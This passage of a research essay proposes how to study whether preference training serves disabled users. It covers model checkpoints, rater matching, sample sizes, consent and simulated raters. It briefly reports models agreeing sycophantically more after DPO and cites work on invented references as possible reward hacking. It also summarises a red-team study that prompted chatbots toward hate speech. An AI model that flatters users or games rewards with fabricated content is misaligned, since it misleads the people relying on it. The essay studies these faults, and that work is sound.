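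One of those rules rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". This is a good principle for access needs, because a blind person knows better than the model whether they can follow a table, but it is a bad one for drug doses. Developers writing principles for disabled users would need to limit the user's authority to matters such as format, goals and how they want to be addressed.

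None of the profiles was used to test whether a model follows a user's stated values while still correcting their mistakes. The results leave some room for optimism, since a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini but by only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't measure whether Opus used the profile to give better answers or made little use of it.

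## Data and evaluation that would answer the question

Gao and colleagues came closest to isolating what preference training does for disabled users, but their raters compared only single sentences. A better study would ask disabled people to use whole answers from several versions of one model that differ only in their preference training.

### Versions of one model

This study needs open models, because researchers can't get the versions of ChatGPT or Claude from before preference training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which examines whether later training makes models invent references, uses open models for the same reason. Some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release with every checkpoint and all the training data, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another release that includes the preference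 pairs.

Researchers have already used checkpoints to help trace one fault, sycophancy, to preference training. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a small Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO as before.

Olmo 3's preference data can't show what happens when few raters are disabled, because the preferences didn't come from human raters. A fixed rule produced 125,000 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are machine-made conversations. To find out, researchers would have to take the checkpoint from before DPO and train it on the preferences of people whose access needs they had recorded.

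| Version | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Untuned | None |
| Ordinary | Comparisons from raters without the need |
| Added | The ordinary comparisons plus some from target-group raters |
| Control | The ordinary comparisons plus equally many from new ordinary raters |
| Target-only | Comparisons from target-group raters alone |

The control is necessary because extra data might improve the model whoever supplied it.

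The number of comparisons to add is hard to predict. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested this for dialect by retraining a small Olmo 2 model with DPO, adding pairs in which the winning reply matched the user's dialect, either African American English or Singlish. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs made no difference, although 20,000 was 14% of the data. Adding 60,000, a third of the data, made the model match users' dialects more in all four training runs, but the gain in one run was about four times the gain in another. Researchers studying disability should therefore try several amounts and train each version more than once.

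At one comparison a minute, 60,000 comparisons would take target-group raters 1,000 hours. Kou and colleagues avoided this by having software write the dialect replies. Disabled people could similarly write and check rules for turning one answer into another, and researchers could then use them to produce pairs in bulk. It is unclear whether the number of pairs or their share of the data mattered. If it was the share, a study with 2,000 ordinary comparisons would need only 1,000 from the target group.

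The added pairs also made the model put dialect into replies to people who wrote standard English. The equivalent fault here would be to stop using tables for everyone. Kou and colleagues fixed this with extra pairs that rewarded plain standard English for those users and penalized exaggerated dialect. The fix worked on the Olmo model, but the gain in matching users' dialects was far smaller on Qwen3-8B. The fix also works only when the question reveals who is asking.

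### Questions, answers and outcomes

Each version of the model would answer the same questions in three forms, with the need unstated, named, or spelled out. For example, a person might ask only how to share a spreadsheet, add that they are blind, or ask for keyboard steps and a description of what they should hear after each one. If the answers fail only when the need is unstated, the model can meet the need but fails to identify when it applies. If they fail even when the need is spelled out, the model may lack the knowledge to meet it, and changing the raters might not help.

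Disabled and non-disabled people would then judge the same pairs of answers without knowing which version wrote each one. If both groups reject an answer, it is probably just a bad answer.

Large blind comparisons of this kind are feasible. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models. These included an ordinary Llama model and a copy the researchers had trained further with DPO on the pooled PRISM preferences. When people saw one reply from each model, they picked the copy 28.5% of the time and the ordinary model 22.0%. Meta had already preference-trained the ordinary model, so the experiment measured the effect of further preference training.

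Those picks also show why the study should measure outcomes. The copy's first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the copy's advantage. Longer replies may be more useful, but the picks alone can't establish whether they are.

| Group | Task | Outcomes |
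|---|---|---|
| Screen reader users | Follow instructions in a real app | Whether they finish; time; wrong turns |
| AAC users | Get across a message they settled on beforehand | Match between the message and the spoken sentence; time; number of selections |
| People with intellectual disabilities | Read an answer about a medicine | Correct answers to questions based on the full source, including its warnings |
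| Neurodivergent users | Carry out a plan with several steps | Steps finished; time; whether they would want that kind of answer again |

Nobody should use an answer to a question if they have already rated answers to it, because they would already know the steps. Evaluations like this are uncommon. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed more than 30 studies and found that the evaluations often didn't directly involve disabled users.

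### Looking at the training itself

Researchers can run a first test before recruiting anyone. Kou and colleagues measured how preference training changed the probability a model gave each of two replies with the same content, only one of which matched the user's dialect. The same method would work for two replies with the same content, only one of which is formatted for a screen reader.

Let q be a question, and let q* be the same question with "I use a screen reader" added. T is an answer with a table, and S gives the same facts in sentences. For any question and answer, c is the change in the answer's log probability per token from before preference training to after it. The "matching bonus" is

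[c(q*, S) − c(q*, T)] − [c(q, S) − c(q, T)].

Suppose training shifts the model towards the table by 0.05 for the plain question and by 0.01 for the question that mentions a screen reader. The bonus is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. The shift is towards the table in both cases, but it is smaller for the screen reader user. Someone who looked only at the model's answers might see a table in both and miss this difference.

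Kou and colleagues found this kind of hidden difference in ten families of open models. After training, the models mostly answered in standard English whichever dialect the user wrote in. But once the researchers adjusted for how likely each reply already was, they found that DPO had favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. Without the adjustment, one family showed the opposite pattern, so the measure must be used carefully. It also measures only what the training favoured, not whether anyone could use the result.

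### Which result would point to which cause

The five versions should give different patterns of results depending on whether a need was missing from the data, outweighed by the majority's preferences, or not captured by the rating task.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The group does equally badly with the untuned and ordinary versions | An earlier stage caused the fault, and preference training didn't correct it |
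| The group does worse with the ordinary version, and a modest number of its own comparisons repairs this | The need was missing from the data |
| Added comparisons help little, but the group does well with the target-only version | Other raters outvoted the group |
| The group prefers the target-only version's answers but does no better with them | The rating task didn't capture the need |

Another check is to compare questions that state the user's need with questions that don't. If other raters outvoted the group, its members should do worst when they don't state their need, and stating it should recover much of the benefit of the target-only version.

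The patterns won't always be clear. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, 20,000 added pairs had no effect even though the user's dialect was visible in the question, so the pairs were probably not outvoted. They may instead have been too weak a signal. The target-only version could also fail because it had little data. To check this, researchers could train another version on equally few comparisons from ordinary raters and see whether it works for those raters.

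Disabled people should also write or edit some of the answers before anyone compares them, so that at least one answer in a pair meets the need.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose screen reader users pick one version's answers 60% of the time, and researchers want an 80% chance of telling this apart from 50%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons they need is about

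[1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.1² = 194.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of models that grade medical answers, reports that detecting a larger effect, a 65% win rate, with 90% power requires about 114 observations.

Comparisons from one person aren't independent, because someone who likes lists will keep picking lists. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model evaluations, warns that treating related results as independent understates the true error. If each person makes m comparisons and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, researchers need to multiply the 194 by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.1.

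| Comparisons per person | Total comparisons | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 272 | 55 |
| 10 | 369 | 37 |
| 20 | 563 | 29 |
| 40 | 951 | 24 |

Collecting more comparisons from each person soon stops helping. However many one person makes, they count as at most ten independent comparisons. Fifteen people, the number of target-group raters in HF4ATS, could therefore supply the equivalent of at most 150, short of the 194 needed. With six people making ten comparisons each, a study could reliably detect only a preference of about 74% or stronger.

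Careless or confused choices increase the required sample size further. If 40% of choices are random, a 60% preference shows up as 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%, and the study needs about 540 independent comparisons. If each person makes ten comparisons, that means roughly 70 to 100 people, depending on how much the random choices weaken the correlation among each person's choices.

The target-group raters in HF4ATS were less consistent than that, with an average self-agreement of about 0.07. At that level, a 60% preference would show up as less than 53%, and detecting it would take about 2,800 independent comparisons. Improving the task would be much easier than finding that many people.

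These figures are for one group. To show that disabled and non-disabled raters differ, with one group at 60% and the other at 50%, researchers would need about 388 independent comparisons from each. If each person makes ten comparisons, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, that is 74 people in each group.

A lab could find 74 dyslexic people fairly easily, but finding 74 people who type by eye gaze would probably take several labs. Small studies should look for large effects. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that open-ended prompts shrink the differences between models and so require more judgements, which is a reason for small studies to test long instructions rather than casual chat.

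Measuring outcomes such as task time can also help, because each person can use answers from both versions on different tasks and serve as their own comparison. If the average difference in task time is half the standard deviation of those differences, about 34 people are enough to detect it. When a study is still too small, a preference result near 50% is not evidence that the group has no preference.

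### Recruitment, tools and consent

If 0.5% of the public have a need, finding 37 of them means screening about 7,400 people. Researchers would do better to recruit through disability organizations, schools and clinics, and to reserve places for beginners, whom these groups may not reach. Re-recruiting earlier raters is also realistic, since Kirk and colleagues' 530 participants were people who had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier.

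Before the study starts, people from each group should try the rating page with their own equipment. The page should have labelled buttons, no time limits and a way to stop and return later. The study should pay by the hour, including for time spent setting up a device or resting. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for a session that took 52 minutes on average.

Before they consent, participants should know whether a company will use their choices to train a commercial product. They should also know how long they have to withdraw, because removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult. For participants with intellectual disabilities, the consent form itself needs to be simplified, and a supporter can help explain it without deciding for them.

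Researchers can protect privacy by storing names separately and publishing choices without detailed profiles. But without those profiles, other researchers can't study people who belong to several small groups. Giving approved researchers controlled access to the full records would be a reasonable compromise.

### Matching raters to the group concerned

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had people try to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups. They sent most of the resulting conversations to matched raters, who belonged to the group under attack. The matched raters judged that the chatbot had broken the rules 45% of the time. For raters from outside the group, the paper's tables give 38% or 39%, though its text says 30%. The difference was clear for hate speech but not statistically significant for stereotypes.

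When two raters disagreed strongly, a third person from the same group read their reasons and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. In *DisaBench*, by contrast, a person without lived experience of disability settled disagreements.

*STAR* matched raters only by race and gender, although it could have tried matching them by disability too. About 44% of its participants reported at least one disability, including anxiety and depression, compared with 8% in Anthropic's survey of its red team. One in eight, or about 39 people, reported a vision disability. That is just over the 37 in the calculation above, but the paper doesn't report how many of them used a screen reader.

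Matching may not be enough if the task gives people no reason to draw on what they know. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested a way to draw out this knowledge in *Activating the Annotator*. They had 104 people each rate the harmfulness of ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. Some people in each half went straight to the ratings. The others first read a short story about a local dispute and discussed their own lives with a chatbot for up to five turns. A model turned the conversation into a first-person account, which the participants could reread while rating.

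| | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, out of 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Relevance to the rater's identity or experience, out of 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Explanations that drew on the rater's own position or knowledge | 51% | 21% |

Recruiting people with direct experience did not significantly change the harm ratings, while the conversation raised them. The lower agreement suggests that the conversation didn't simply teach everyone the same answer. But people who have just discussed their experiences may guess that the researchers want them to find more harm. Munir and colleagues also wrote the posts to divide readers, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material.

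Disability was one of seven themes the chatbot could explore, but the researchers didn't recruit anyone on that basis. A conversation like this might help disabled raters notice pity or condescension they usually let pass. It seems less useful for testing whether a table is accessible, since a blind person hears the problem as soon as the screen reader starts.

The procedure would also need changes. Each rating required an explanation of at least 50 words, which would take someone writing two words a minute 25 minutes. To discourage AI-written text, the researchers blocked pasting and relied on the recruitment website's speed checks. Many AAC users write in their own software and paste the result, so these precautions could exclude them. Of 12 AI-written accounts the researchers checked, five contained something the conversation didn't support. Disabled raters should be able to correct or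 skip such accounts.

### Comparisons, ratings, edits or criteria

The form of the question can change the result. Kirk and colleagues had people both rank four models and rate each from 0 to 100. The top-rated model was also ranked first only 69% of the time. The ratings showed a small advantage for personalized training that the first-place rankings did not.

Comparisons between two answers suit people who can easily read or hear both, and DPO can use them directly. But they don't record how much a choice mattered, and they double the reading. Rating one answer at a time requires people to remember less and can record that an answer was unusable, but one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. A yes or no, as used in KTO, is probably the best format to try next for people with intellectual disabilities.

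Edits are more informative. If a blind person replaces "click the green button" with a keyboard shortcut, the developer learns what was wrong and gets a training pair in which the edited answer is preferred to the original. But editing is hard work for someone who types slowly, and few people can correct an answer about a subject they are trying to learn.

Written criteria achieve the most for the effort they take. A small group of screen reader users could agree that every instruction must work without a mouse, and a model could then check thousands of answers against that rule. But the model may apply the rule badly, and people often don't recognize a need until they get an answer that doesn't meet it.

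A sensible order would be to watch disabled people use a model's answers, have them turn the failures into criteria, and generate training pairs from those criteria. Disabled raters could then spend their time on comparisons and outcome tests that check whether the criteria worked.

### Simulated disabled raters

The cheap alternative is to tell a language model that it is blind or autistic and have it do the rating. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well models represent 16 groups, including people with impaired vision and people with ADHD. They compared answers from four models with answers written by 3,200 people, some writing as members of their own group and others imitating a group they didn't belong to.

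When the models described life with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 tests. On immigration, GPT-4 wrote that it saw the issue differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person's opinion on immigration is unlikely to depend on seeing those images, though a sighted person pretending to be blind might well write that it does.

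The models' answers were also less varied than people's. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions, and raising its randomness until it produced nonsense didn't fix this. Developers who relied on simulated raters would therefore miss important disagreements within a group.

These were 2023 models, and the researchers also found little misportrayal in rating tasks, though they tested those only for race and gender. Later work still gives reason for caution. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen (2026) found that models greatly overestimate how well identity predicts people's attitudes. A simulated autistic rater might reject every figure of speech, even though many autistic people use them happily.

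Kirk and colleagues provide the closest test of simulated preferences. They had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's PRISM profile. The simulated participants ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as the real ones. But when GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When it held its own conversations, it identified the favourite 32% of the time, and it ranked the first model listed as best 45% of the time.

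A correct overall ranking is enough for some purposes, but it does little to identify a minority whose choices differ from everyone else's. Simulated raters may also share the assistant's errors. If the assistant's instructions refer to a menu that doesn't exist, a model simulating a blind rater may have similar training data, miss the error and give the instructions full marks.

Wang and colleagues accept simulation for some purposes, such as pilot studies, where it could catch confusing questions before anyone spends an hour answering them. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), which describes a tool for designers, takes a similar view and rules out replacing neurodivergent participants with its simulations.

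Simulating a blind user's screen reader would be safer than simulating the user. A script can run an answer through a screen reader, measure how many seconds of speech come before the first instruction, and check whether a table loses its headings. Developers could run this check on every answer in a training set and ask disabled people only about what the software can't settle.
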